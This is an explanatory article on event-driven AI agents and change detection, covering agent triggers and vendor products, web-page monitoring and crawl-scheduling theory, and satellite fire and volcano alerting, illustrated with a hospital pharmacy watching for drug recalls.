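# Event-driven AI agents: how agents watch for change and act without being asked

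## What it means for an agent to act on events

An event-driven AI agent is software that uses a language model and starts work when something changes, such as when a regulator publishes a notice, an email arrives, or a new satellite image shows a clearing in a forest. The chatbots most people know do nothing until someone types. An event-driven agent needs a person only at the start, to say what to look for and what to do about it, and may then wait for months. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer such agents, as do several makers of programming tools, but the products differ considerably in how and how quickly they notice changes.

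A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it tools. The program first describes the tools to the model, such as one that fetches a web page, searches a stock database or sends an email. In a tool call, the model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model can keep making calls until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

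The model does nothing between runs, so any agent that "watches" something, such as an inbox, depends on other software to stay on, detect changes and start the model. This software is often ordinary. Even an agent with an excellent model can start late, or never start, because of a badly set timer.

### A worked example: the medicines regulator

Suppose a hospital's chief pharmacist tells an agent to watch the web page where the national medicines regulator posts recalls and safety warnings. When a notice concerns a medicine that the hospital stocks, the agent must brief the pharmacist on duty. If the notice takes stock out of use, the agent may also draft an order for replacements, which a person will check and send. This is a *standing instruction*, which someone gives once to authorise the agent to act on future events.

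At 9:10 one morning, the regulator posts a recall of several batches of an injectable antibiotic. The new entry is an *event*, a recorded change in the world or in a system. The pharmacy has a *monitor* on the page, meaning a standing watch on one source or question with a condition to look for, and it detects the entry at its next check. The next step is the *wake decision*, the choice made for each event of whether to start the agent. The *trigger* is the rule or model that turns an event into the start of agent work. Here it could be a list of the medicines the hospital buys, or a small language model that reads each notice. If the agent starts, it begins a *response run*, in which it reads the recall, looks up which batches are on the shelves, writes the briefing and drafts the order.

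*Reaction time* runs from the moment a condition becomes true to the moment the agent completes its response. It includes the time before the monitor detects the condition. For example, a condition might become true at 9:10, and the agent might take ten minutes to respond once the monitor detects it. If the monitor checks once a day at 8:00, the reaction time is 23 hours. If it checks every hour on the hour, the reaction time is one hour.

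The wake decision can go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a response to an event that did not deserve one, such as a corrected spelling on an old notice. A *missed event* is one that deserved a response but got none, perhaps because the notice used a brand name missing from the pharmacy's list. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, calls these errors intrusion and missed help, and treats both as harmful. On any one day, a missed recall is much worse for the pharmacy, because the recalled drug may reach a patient, while a needless briefing wastes only a few minutes. But a pharmacist who gets needless briefings every day will probably stop reading them.

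*Intervention depth* is how much the agent does on its own. It can prepare material, suggest an action, or carry the action out. The briefing is prepared material, and the draft order is a suggestion. Sending the order would be carrying out the action, which the chief pharmacist has not allowed the agent to do.

### Four ways for work to start

The familiar way to start an agent is to send it a request. The pharmacist types a question about this week's recalls and the agent answers it. *About Copilot automations*, which documents the coding agent of the software-hosting service GitHub, explains that a user gives the agent a task each time in a manual session, but defines an automation's task once and it runs whenever its trigger fires.

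The agent can also start work on a schedule. Every morning at 8:00 it opens the notices page and looks for anything new, whether or not the regulator has posted. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a scheduled task can use up part of a subscriber's allowance even when it posts no update, because the model has still done its processing. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, a timer that runs every ten minutes sends an agent 144 messages a day. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that each of these messages counts towards the bill.

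An external event starts the agent when another system reports a change, usually through a *webhook*, a web address that a service calls to report an event. GitHub's servers handle every pull request (a proposed change to code), so they can report each one as soon as someone opens it, and the agent doesn't run on days without any.

The remaining way is the agent's own periodic review, which developers often call a "heartbeat". OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, introduced heartbeats as regular turns, every 30 minutes by default, in which the model looks over its main conversation and raises anything that needs attention. Unlike a scheduled job, which carries a particular task, a heartbeat leaves the model to work out whether there is anything to do. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that in the company's Hermes agent, a heartbeat also runs inside an existing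 conversation, where the model can see everything already said, while a scheduled job opens a new session each time. In one setup in *PM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents remember to do things later, the model can turn on a heartbeat every 30 or 60 minutes, and its instructions include a warning that the heartbeats will not line up with the moments when something needs doing.

A heartbeat still runs on a timer. OpenClaw has since merged the feature into ordinary automation jobs, each with its own schedule and prompt (*Heartbeat migration*). This suggests that heartbeats differed from other scheduled jobs in what the model was asked to do and the information available to it.

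Sources disagree about where event-driven work begins. Microsoft lists the passing of a set amount of time among its event triggers, so a daily check would qualify. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), which rates medical agents on a list of abilities, uses a stricter definition. It gives full marks for event-triggered activation only when outside signals start the agent automatically and in real time. An agent that relies on scheduled polling gets partial credit, and one that runs only on prompts gets none. The stricter definition seems more helpful because it distinguishes systems that run the model on every check from those that run it only after a change. Real deployments mix schedules and outside events. According to Anthropic's documentation, a single task in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run every night, when another program calls it, and on every new pull request.

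### Push that rests on polling

Engineers describe the same difference in terms of how a program gets information. With *pull*, the program requests the information. With *push*, the source sends the information when it changes, without a new request each time. *Polling* is repeated pull, in which a program keeps checking the same source for changes.

Vendors like to describe their monitoring services as push. Parallel (2025), which sells web search to AI developers, launched a service called Monitor in November 2025. The company argued that the web had worked by pull for over thirty years and that Monitor reversed the model. A developer writes a query once, and Monitor sends a notification when new matching information appears, like "a webhook for the entire web". When Monitor became generally available in May 2026, Parallel told developers, "Your agent doesn't check the web on a loop".

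Parallel's computers run the loop instead of the customer's. The sample request in the launch announcement sets the frequency to one day. According to Parallel's documentation, a monitor runs once when the developer creates it and then on a fixed schedule. The company recommends hourly runs for fast-moving topics, daily runs for most news and weekly runs for slower matters. Parallel promises real-time notifications in its guide to Monitor's webhooks, and they may well be sent in real time, but they report what an hourly, daily or weekly check has found. If a notice goes up just after a daily check, it is nearly a day old when the notification arrives.

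This is still useful because the customer doesn't have to build the checking machinery, and the customer's own agent runs only when Monitor has found something relevant. But an ordinary web page can't send a notification when it changes, so unless the regulator offers another way to get updates, some machine has to keep checking the page. Push can work from end to end only when the source itself sends out events, as GitHub does. ChatGPT supports both arrangements for Gmail. In OpenAI's example, a user asks to be told when a package is delivered, and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the mailbox. Subscribers to the more expensive plans can instead create a task that starts when a message arrives.

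### From database rules to ambient agents

The basic pattern dates from the late 1980s, when researchers on the HiPAC project, who wanted databases to react to changes without a query from a user, developed what they called event-condition-action rules. Each rule specifies a kind of change, a test and a response. For example, when a row in the stock table changes, the database checks whether the quantity is below 20 and, if so, adds a line to the reorder table. Commercial databases adopted the idea as "triggers", and the SQL standard included them in 1999. These rules could respond only to changes inside their own database.

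Publish/subscribe systems, which developed over the same years, carried events between programs. A sender publishes a message under a topic, and an intermediary passes a copy to every program that has subscribed to that topic. The sender needs no information about the receivers, so a new receiver can be added without changing the sender. Banks used such systems to distribute prices across trading floors. A consumer version, IFTTT (short for "if this then that"), appeared in 2011. It let anyone pair a trigger from one menu with an action from another, for instance to save every photo from a social network to a storage account.

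Language-model agents started in chat and adopted this pattern later. In January 2025 LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, named the event-driven kind "ambient agents", a term that has remained in use. *Introducing ambient agents*, by its chief executive, Harrison Chase (2025), defines them as agents that listen to a stream of events and act on it, and may handle several events at once. His main example was an email assistant that had been drafting his replies for months. He described several points at which such agents should stop and consult a person. He also noted that many of them run on a schedule to check for new events, so the "stream" is often another case of polling.

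In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *LIVE*, Chase says a person can hold roughly one chat conversation at a time, while thousands of events can each have an agent working on them. He adds that because nobody is waiting for a reply, an ambient agent can take longer, make many more tool calls and include steps for planning or checking its own work. The extra time suits email better than a drug recall, where the affected batches are still on the ward even if nobody is waiting for a reply.

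### What the language model adds

Event, condition and action are all still there in the new products. What has changed is who, or what, can interpret the last two.

With a language model, the condition that triggers an agent can now be written as an ordinary sentence. A database rule can test whether a title contains the word "recall", but it can't test whether a notice affects a medicine that the hospital stocks unless someone has already built tables linking brand names, ingredients and batch numbers. A language model can read the notice alongside the stock list and judge. *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a help page for Google's personal agent, gives as a sample condition an email from one's manager "with an action item for me", which no keyword filter would capture reliably. Parallel advises its customers to describe what they are looking for in natural language,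 saying this works better than strings of keywords, but it is a seller and gives no measurements.

No one has to write out the agent's response in advance. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool calls Claude Code when errors in a running program pass a threshold. The agent retrieves the record of where the program failed, compares it with recent changes to the code and opens a draft pull request with a proposed fix. The steps it takes depend on the fault, because the developer has written only a general instruction.

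This freedom has limits. Microsoft states that a Copilot Studio agent does not invent new actions on the spot and can select only from those its author has defined. The model chooses the steps, their order and the content of each. If the pharmacy's agent has no tool for sending orders, and no other tool that could be used to send them, no wording in a notice can make it send an order.

Many of these systems still use exact matching as a first filter, where it takes little compute and is easy to inspect. Claude Code's pull-request triggers, for example, accept text patterns, and Anthropic warns users that the pattern `hotfix` matches only a title consisting of that single word. Matching any title that contains the word requires `.*hotfix.*`. A user who leaves out the `.*` will keep missing events, but someone can find the mistake by reading the pattern. A condition in plain English avoids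 this kind of mistake, but the model has to interpret it afresh for each event and may read two similar notices differently.

### What the products offer now

Both schedules and events can now start most of the leading assistants and coding agents. ChatGPT subscribers on paid plans can schedule tasks as often as hourly. On the Plus plan and above, activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub can also start tasks, up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) describes separate recurring tasks for the company's coding agent, Codex. Gemini Spark accepts schedules, Gmail filters and "topic monitors" on subjects such as news or local events, with at most 50 active at once. Copilot Studio agents can respond to a new file or a finished task in Microsoft's office software. According to xAI's *Skills and routines*, Grok Bot runs on a schedule or in response to messages, emails and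 webhook calls. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced in April that schedules, calls from other programs and GitHub events could start Claude Code. The feature, since renamed scheduled tasks, is still a research preview. GitHub's Copilot responds to new issues and to new or updated pull requests, and in August GitHub (2026) added comments containing chosen text as a trigger. Cursor's *Automations* has perhaps the longest list of triggers, including error reports from Sentry and incident alarms from PagerDuty. Few of these companies say much about how quickly their monitors notice a change. Google cautions that Spark's monitors are a poor fit for time-critical jobs, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale, and watching for urgent drug recalls seems to be another such job.

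## Detecting changes on the web

To check a web page for changes, a monitor has to fetch the page, work out what is different and decide whether the difference matters. Programs did this long before language models existed, and the process has changed little since. The hospital pharmacy's monitor follows these steps each time it checks the regulator's notices.

### From a fetched page to an event

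The monitor starts by requesting the page. It can include the date of its stored copy in the request, and if the page hasn't changed since then, many servers will reply with that fact instead of sending the page again. If the monitor stores an error page or login screen as the new version, it will report that every recall has disappeared, and at the next successful check it will report them all as new.

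Next the monitor strips out irrelevant material such as menus, advertisements, scripts and the line showing today's date. It must do this before the comparison, which often begins with a checksum, a short code computed from the text. Identical texts always have the same checksum, and changing even one character almost always changes it, so the monitor can stop if the checksum matches the stored one. A visitor counter left in the text would make the page look changed at every check.

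When the checksums differ, the monitor compares the new version with the old one. In *WebVigil*, Chakravarthy, Jacob and colleagues described an early system for this, from about 2002. Users could watch for changes to links, images, particular words, a phrase, a table or a list. They could also combine these, for instance by asking for a daily email about changes to the links and images on a gallery's page. Links and words were fairly easy to track because the program only had to report which had appeared or disappeared. Phrases were harder because a phrase can move when someone edits the text above it. The program found a phrase by assuming that the words around it stayed much the same, so it could lose track of the phrase if an editor rewrote the whole paragraph.

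A monitor that keeps only the last version of a page can report the same item twice. If an editor takes down a notice to correct it and restores it an hour later, the monitor treats it as new. To avoid this, the monitor also needs a record of what it has already reported.

A monitor can also miss a large change that happens in small steps. Suppose it ignores changes below 2% in a supplier's price and replaces its stored price at every check. The price could then rise by 1% a week for a year, about 68% in total, without triggering a report. Comparing each price with the last one *reported* avoids this.

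The monitor tests whatever remains against the condition, using a keyword list or a language model. Testing at this stage saves money because the model processes only new material. The model also needs some of the surrounding text, since a line such as "two further batches added" is useless without the name of the medicine above it.

Finally, the monitor merges reports of the same event. The antibiotic recall may appear on the regulator's page, in a letter from the manufacturer and in a dozen news articles. Matching the medicine, batch numbers and date would join them correctly. Matching on general meaning is riskier, because if the manufacturer recalls more batches of the same drug a week later, the two notices will read almost alike, and the monitor could merge them and hide the second recall.

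If the monitor replaces its stored copy before recording the event and crashes between the two steps, the next comparison finds no difference and the event is lost.

### Streams and snapshots

Parallel's Monitor comes in two forms. One, the *event stream* monitor, starts from a query. The sample query in Parallel's *Monitor API Quickstart* asks for funding announcements by AI start-ups. The sample event is one sentence about a company raising $50 million, with a link to the article, the reasoning and a confidence level. The webhook message carries only identifiers, which the customer's program uses to fetch the event.

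For a *snapshot* monitor, the customer first runs a research task, such as listing a company's executives. Monitor then repeats the task on a schedule and compares each answer with the previous one. Parallel recommends asking for answers with named fields, because Monitor can compare those field by field but compares free text only as a whole. According to Parallel's *Events*, the customer receives the changed fields, with sources and reasoning for each, along with the full previous answer.

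For the pharmacy, a new recall is an event and suits a stream. Whether a certain antibiotic is in short supply is a state and better suits a snapshot, because it can change without any announcement. For example, the regulator might delete the drug from a list.

The two forms are likely to fail in different ways. A snapshot compares answers written by a model, and the model may give a different answer the next time because it found a different article, even though nothing has happened. Parallel promises to report only "material" changes, which should filter out differences in wording but can't filter out a wrong answer.

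An event stream can report only what its search turns up. According to *A Really Simple System for Web Scale RSS*, a 2006 paper, Google Alerts at that time required a page to rank in the top 20 results, so it could easily miss a notice on an obscure page. Parallel builds its services on its own index of the web, so an hourly run can probably find a notice only after the index has picked it up. Customers can restrict a monitor to chosen sites, which should cut irrelevant results but wouldn't make the index pick up new pages faster.

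A lack of alerts also needs checking, because a run may have found nothing or broken down. Parallel records the first as a "completion" and the second as an "error", and it can send a webhook message for either. A pharmacy that subscribes only to detections can't tell which happened.

Parallel's *Pricing* lists $3 per 1,000 runs for the "lite" version, meant for narrow queries, and $10 for the "base" version, meant for broad ones. In July, Parallel (2026) described a $5 monthly credit that buys 1,666 runs, which matches the lite price. An hourly monitor runs 8,760 times a year, so it costs about $26 a year with lite or $88 with base.

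Parallel claims that lite matches the quality of its "core" research tasks, and base matches that of its "pro" tasks, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Its price list supports the cost claim, since core tasks are $25 per 1,000 and pro tasks are $100, but the company offers no measurements of quality. It also claims high *precision* for both versions (most of the events they report are genuine) and higher *recall* for base (it finds more of the genuine events). It gives no figures for these either, so a buyer who wants to know how many false alarms and missed events to expect will have to run the monitor alongside a person for a few weeks.

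### Keeping a copy current

Search engines had to work out how often to fetch pages long before agents did, because they keep copies of far more pages than they can constantly refetch. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, judged a copy by its *freshness*, the average share of time for which it matches the live page. They assumed that a page changes at random at an average rate λ, with each change independent of the others (a Poisson process). The chance that the page is still unchanged at a time t after a fetch is then e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval T between fetches gives:

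freshness = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a page changes once a day on average and the crawler (the program that fetches pages) fetches it once a day, λT is 1 and freshness is 63%. The copy is out of date from each change until the next fetch. To reach 80%, the crawler must visit about twice as often as the page changes.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the pattern this assumption predicts. Daily visits can't show when changes happen within a day. A regulator that publishes only in office hours doesn't update its pages at random times of day, so the pharmacy would do well to move its night-time checks into the working day.

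A crawler with a limited number of fetches has to share them among its pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that, whenever pages change at different rates, visiting them all equally often gives higher average freshness than visiting each in proportion to how often it changes.

They explained why with an example in which one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make only one fetch a day. If it fetches the slow page at midday, there is an even chance that the day's change has already happened and the copy will stay correct for the remaining half day. The expected gain is therefore a quarter of a day. Fetching the fast page instead gains only 1/36 of a day, because the page soon changes again.

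Visiting every page equally often isn't the best schedule either. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out the optimum for a crawler that makes five fetches a day across five pages, which change one, two, three, four and five times a day. The crawler should fetch them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day respectively, so it never fetches the page that changes most often.

Earlier work had to compute the best fetch rates numerically, which is impractical for large collections, and treated all pages as equally important. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact solution that accounts for importance, for crawlers that visit at random moments. The method ranks pages by importance divided by change rate and never fetches those below a cut-off. It takes little longer than sorting the list. Suppose two equally important pages change nine times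 a day and once a day, and the crawler can make four fetches a day. The method fetches the fast-changing page 1.5 times a day on average and the slow one 2.5 times. With two fetches a day or fewer, it never fetches the fast-changing page. The paper also converts the rates for random visits into a regular schedule, which reached 99% of the best possible freshness in simulations.

A search engine can reasonably ignore the pages that change most often if its goal is to have as many correct copies as possible, but the pharmacy can't ignore a page just because the regulator posts on it often.

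### Finding events quickly

The pharmacy needs each notice soon after publication, even if a newer one has since appeared above it. *Optimizing Static and Adaptive Probing Schedules for Rapid Event Detection* (Mahmoody, Kornaropoulos and Upfal, 2015) distinguishes this kind of monitoring, which needs every item, from crawling that needs only the latest copy and can miss intermediate versions. In its model, items stay visible until the next fetch, which finds everything that has appeared since the last one. The aim is to minimize the total delay.

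Suppose a source produces λ events a day and the monitor fetches it f times a day at regular intervals. An event is detected after half an interval on average, or 1/(2f) days, so the delays for a day's events add up to λ/(2f) days. As f increases, this total falls at a rate of λ/(2f²). The best division of fetches among sources makes this rate the same for every source, since otherwise moving some fetches from one source to another would reduce the overall delay. The rates are equal when f is proportional to the square root of λ.

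Suppose an agent can make four fetches a day across two sources, one with nine events a day and the other with one. Dividing the fetches in proportion to the square roots of the event rates, 3 and 1, gives the busy source three fetches and the quiet source one. The average delay is then four hours for events from the busy source and twelve hours for events from the quiet one. Since nine in ten events come from the busy source, the mean delay across all events is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12, or 4.8 hours.

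If each source gets two fetches a day, events wait six hours on average. A proportional split gives the busy source 3.6 fetches a day and the quiet one 0.4. The busy source's events then wait an average of only 3 hours 20 minutes, but the quiet source's wait 30 hours, so the mean across all events is still six hours. The argument behind Mahmoody and colleagues' lower bound shows that no schedule with four fetches a day can bring the mean below 4.8 hours. Sia, Cho and Cho had already derived a very similar rule for news feeds in *Efficient Monitoring Algorithm for Fast News Alerts* (2007).

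The fetches should also be evenly spaced. Fetching at random times at the same average rates doubles the mean delay to 9.6 hours, because random timing leaves some long gaps, and an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

Mahmoody and colleagues found that another rule, always fetching the source that probably holds the most undiscovered events, can work very badly. When each source in a list produces events at half the rate of the one before, this rule leaves an average backlog larger than a quarter of the number of sources. Choosing sources at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of their rates, keeps the average backlog below six however long the list is.

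The square-root rule treats an hour's delay as equally harmful for every event, which is wrong for the pharmacy. The same algebra works if we multiply each source's event rate by the harm of an hour's delay before taking the square root. If an hour's delay did nine times as much harm for a recall as for trade news, a recall page with one notice a day should be fetched as often as a trade-news page with nine.

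### When new events replace old ones

The square-root rule stops working when a page shows only its latest item, such as a "current warning" box on a home page. If two warnings appear between fetches, the monitor misses the first. If warnings appear at random, the share it catches is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), the same as the freshness formula. With one warning a day on average and one fetch a day, it misses 37% of warnings.

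To catch as many events as possible on pages like this, the monitor should fetch in proportion to the event rate, the same rule that does badly for freshness. Each fetch can catch at most one event, and the benefit of fetching more often depends only on how many events the monitor expects per interval. The best division makes that number equal for all sources. For the two sources above, the best rule depends on the aim:

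| Four daily fetches (busy + quiet source) | Average freshness of the two copies | Mean delay if events stay visible | Events caught per day, of 10, if each replaces the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 2 + 2 | 50% | 6 hours | 2.8 |
| Square root: 3 + 1 | 47% | 4.8 hours | 3.5 |
| Proportional: 3.6 + 0.4 | 37% | 6 hours | 3.7 |

Even the best division of fetches misses most of the events. More fetches would help, but it is better to find a source that keeps its old items, such as an archive or a numbered list of notices. If the notices are numbered, a gap in the numbers collected also shows that the monitor has missed something.

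Many sources fall between the two extremes. A news feed may list its 20 most recent entries, for example, so the monitor loses some only if more than 20 appear between fetches. *A resource allocation policy for delay minimization in fetching capacitated feeds* proposes a schedule for feeds of limited size that accounts for both delay and lost entries. Other pages remove items after a while. If a notice stays up for six hours and the monitor checks once a day, the chance of seeing it is one in four. In *Quality of Monitoring of Stochastic Events by Periodic and Proportional-Share Scheduling*, Yau, Yip and colleagues analysed a similar problem for sensors that watch a place for part of each cycle. They showed that how much information is captured depends on the length of the events and of the cycle, as well as on the share of time spent watching.

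### Schedules that learn

All these rules require change rates, which a new monitor has to estimate. Counting the checks that find a change gives an underestimate, because a daily comparison can't distinguish one change from three. But if changes are random, the share of checks that find nothing should be e^(−λT), where λ is the change rate and T is the time between checks, so the monitor can solve for λ. Finding a change on 63% of days suggests about one change a day, and finding one on 95% of days suggests about three. If every check finds a change, the rate could be almost any higher number, and the monitor has to check more often to estimate it.

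When events stay visible, the monitor can count them to estimate each source's rate. Mahmoody and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts by treating all sources alike. At each step it picks a source at random, with probability proportional to the square root of the source's estimated rate, then counts the new events and updates the estimate. It treats a source where it has found nothing as having produced one event, so the probability of picking that source never falls to zero.

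They proved that this schedule approaches the best random one, and added that it adjusts when rates change. The adjustment could be very slow, however, because each estimate is an average over all the time since the start. After a quiet year, one busy week would hardly change the estimate. The pharmacy would need one that gives more weight to recent weeks.

*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler developed at Google for crawling at the scale of a search engine. The scheduler calculates the value of fetching each page now and picks the page with the highest value. Each page's value depends only on its own data, so many machines can share the work, and a new estimate for one page doesn't require recalculating the whole schedule. The researchers ruled out reinforcement learning, in which the crawler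 would learn a schedule by trial and error, because it takes too much computation at this scale. The scheduler can also use hints from publishers about which pages have changed.

### Notification by the publisher

One common hint about which pages have changed is the sitemap, a file in which a website lists its pages and can give the date each last changed. A crawler still has to fetch the sitemap, but one file can cover thousands of pages.

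IndexNow, which Microsoft and the Russian search company Yandex launched in 2021, lets a website send search engines the addresses of changed pages. The site's owner proves control of the site by placing a key file on its server. The message doesn't include the new content, so the search engine still has to fetch the page. Only search engines receive the message, so the pharmacy's agent would benefit indirectly, through a fresher search index.

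WebSub, a World Wide Web Consortium standard since 2018, can notify the pharmacy of changes. The publisher names a *hub*, a server that passes on updates. The pharmacy gives the hub a webhook address, and the hub checks that the pharmacy asked to subscribe. When the publisher reports a change, the hub sends the new content to every subscriber. If the regulator offered WebSub, the pharmacy could receive a recall within seconds without polling. Its software would have to keep renewing the subscription, though, because subscriptions expire.

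Publishers' signals that a page has changed can be missing or wrong. Busa-Fekete and colleagues examined a dataset of about 18.5 million web addresses in which only 4% had change signals, although those pages made up 26% of the total when weighted by importance. In their check of sitemap signals, a real change followed fewer than 20% of the signals, and fewer than half of real changes came with one. Earlier researchers had assumed that the signals were perfect. Part of the reason for the errors is that a publisher may count a corrected typo or a new page header as a change, while a search engine may ignore both.

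Their scheduler therefore treats each signal as weak evidence. If one signal in five is genuine, each signal multiplies the estimated chance that the stored copy is still current by 0.8, so two signals bring it down to 0.64. The estimate also falls over time to account for changes that produce no signal. In simulations with false signals, this method did better in almost every case than ignoring the signals or treating them all as genuine. Treating them all as genuine wasted fetches on pages with many false signals, and it did worse as the number of pages grew.

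The pharmacy could use signals in much the same way, checking early when one arrives and keeping its regular checks to catch changes that come without a signal.

### The load on websites

Each check also uses the website's server, even when nothing has changed. For a page that changes once a day, 96% of hourly checks find nothing new. If 1,000 hospitals each ran their own hourly monitor, the regulator's server would answer 24,000 requests a day to report one change. One shared monitor would need 24 requests a day, plus a message to each hospital when something changed.

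Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of the crawling traffic of major search engines goes to pages that haven't changed. *Best Practices For Aggregating Alerts*, a 2008 document from the UN's weather agency, WMO, describes polling as the usual way to collect public warnings from feeds, with a significant trade-off between delay and server load.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone, though visitors can ignore the request. They can also set the server to refuse visitors that send requests too often, or block automated visitors entirely. Some may refuse permission when asked. Before their daily crawl in 1999, Cho and Garcia-Molina asked the operators of 400 popular sites for permission, and only 270 sites remained in the study afterwards.

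When a website refuses a monitor's request, the monitor should report a failed check, because the refusal doesn't show whether the page has changed. If it records "no change" instead, a pharmacist using it to watch for recalls will assume there have been none.

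## Detecting changes in satellite images and other sensor data

A satellite that photographs the same hillside a few times a day is polling it, much as the pharmacy's monitor polls the regulator's page. The hillside can't send an alert, so a fire that starts just after one pass goes undetected until the next. Comparing satellite images is harder than comparing web pages. Two photographs of an unchanged forest never match exactly, because the sunlight, weather and camera angle differ, so a checksum can't show whether the forest has changed. Software has to determine whether a difference is large enough to matter, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

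### From image to alert

A satellite stores each image until it comes within range of a ground station, then transmits it. Software on the ground matches every pixel to a place on the map and lines the image up with earlier ones. If two images are misaligned by even one pixel, roads and the edges of fields look like changes.

A cloud mask then marks the pixels hidden by clouds or their shadows, which the software has to count as unseen rather than unchanged. Clouds can block the view as much as two-thirds of the time, according to *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), an article from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

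The software compares the remaining pixels with earlier images. To find deforestation, for example, it can calculate how green each pixel is and look for a sharp fall. A classifier then has to identify the cause, since felling, drought and autumn all make a forest less green. Checking whether the change persists in later images helps, but it can take days. Finally, the software merges neighbouring changed pixels into one alert with a place, a time and usually a confidence level.

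An active fire is easier to find because its heat shows up in a single image. *NASA Satellite Observations and Tools for Fire and Smoke Monitoring* (Mendes, 2026) puts the ground at about 300 kelvin and flames at 1,000 or more. At a wavelength of 3.74 micrometres, a surface at 1,000 kelvin gives off about 8,000 times as much radiation as the same area at 300. VIIRS, an instrument on three American weather satellites, measures this wavelength in pixels 375 metres across. A flaming fire of 20 square metres fills one seven-thousandth of such a pixel but gives off slightly more radiation than the rest of the pixel, making it about twice as bright. At 11 micrometres, the same fire adds less than 1%. Warm ground brightens a pixel at both wavelengths, so software can tell it from a fire by comparing them.

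That calculation leaves out reflected sunlight, which makes fires harder to pick out by day. Mendes gives 20 square metres as roughly the smallest flaming fire that VIIRS can detect in good daytime conditions, and 2 square metres at night. Smoke, tree cover and steep terrain can hide a fire. The alert gives the centre of the pixel as the location, so the fire may be more than 250 metres away.

### Where the delay comes from

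NASA's public fire service, FIRMS, draws on 15 satellites. In *Data Tool in Focus*, NASA promises worldwide data within three hours of an observation. Over the continental United States, ground stations receive the data directly as the satellite passes, and *Wildfire Detection in the US and Canada Within a Minute* reports a delay of less than 60 seconds from observation to detection.

The wait for the next satellite pass is now the larger problem. Satellites in low orbit can pass over a given area only three or four times a day (Callaway, 2026, *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control*). With four evenly spaced passes, a new fire goes unseen for three hours on average and six at worst. Cutting transmission and processing from three hours to one minute reduces the average delay from six hours to about three, and faster processing can't reduce it much further. Weather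 satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, take several images an hour, but at about 35,000 kilometres up they are too far away to detect the small fires that crews could put out quickly.

More satellites would shorten the wait. The company Muon Space builds the FireSat network for the non-profit Earth Fire Alliance, and the network's first three operational satellites reached orbit in July 2026. FireSat can detect fires as small as a two-car garage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'Game-changing' satellites launch from CA to detect and track wildfires* (2026). With 50 satellites in orbit, it should check high-risk areas every 20 minutes, according to Darth Sahara's *Первый спутниковый флот для поиска лесных пожаров до их распространения начал работу* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The average wait would then be ten minutes. Callaway expects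 the rest of the satellites within four years.

Greece already uses a commercial system of four small thermal satellites from the German company OroraTech (TechSpot, *Greece is using thermal satellites to spot wildfires before people do*, 2026). Mendes estimates that a satellite in polar orbit makes one or two observations a day. If OroraTech's satellites each make about as many, together they observe each hillside four to eight times a day, so even perfectly spaced passes would leave gaps of three to six hours.

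### When one observation orders another

A single sensor usually can't cover a wide area in fine detail. One solution is to find possible changes with a wide-view sensor and then point a sharper, narrow-view one at them.

For over a dozen years, NASA used a satellite called Earth Observing One, or EO-1, to automatically photograph volcanoes where other satellites had detected heat. Two of those satellites, Terra and Aqua, together passed over every volcano about four times a day, recording heat in pixels a kilometre across. Software at the University of Hawaii searched their images for hot spots and published what it found. Programs at JPL collected these alerts by checking websites or receiving emails, then compared them with rules written by volcanologists. If a rule matched, a planning program tried to fit a new observation into EO-1's schedule without displacing anything more important.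 EO-1 then photographed the volcano in far finer detail, and software on board extracted the heat signature and sent it down before the full image.

The rules could differ by volcano. Kilauea in Hawaii is active so often that a scientist might require several confident alerts from different tracking systems, but might accept a single doubtful alert for a quieter volcano. These are event-condition-action rules like those databases used, except that the action is taking a satellite image.

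From 2004 to 2017, this network processed over 100,000 alerts and acquired thousands of images with no human involvement, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. The software planned everything EO-1 did except changes of orbit, while people set the scientific goals and priorities. Responses were slow by today's standards, typically taking up to 48 hours, because EO-1 had to wait until its orbit brought it near the target. Before the network existed, the same process took weeks.

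In July 2025, JPL began testing a much faster version, called Dynamic Targeting, in which one satellite does both jobs in a single pass. CogniSAT-6, a satellite the size of a briefcase, tilts its camera 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. A neural network on board marks the clouds, and a second program finds the strip with the least cloud. The satellite then swings back and photographs that strip as it passes overhead. The sequence takes 60 to 90 seconds, and the image analysis may use only six of them. To save time, the satellite reads out just three of its camera's 32 colour bands.

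The onboard software therefore decided where to point the camera, within limits that engineers had set. They had trained the cloud detector and calculated in advance which angle would bring each strip into view. The calculation had to allow for the Earth's rotation, which can move the target by about 40 kilometres in 90 seconds. JPL had completed eight flight tests by the end of August 2025.

These tests avoided clouds, and JPL left the search for fires to later flights. Fires may be harder for CogniSAT-6 to detect because its camera records only visible and near-infrared light. NASA JPL warns that heat detection without longer wavelengths can confuse fires with vegetation, which reflects near-infrared light strongly. In January 2025, the satellite's onboard software identified active plumes from the Palisades fire in Los Angeles (NASA JPL, 2025), but the satellite did not use them to steer.

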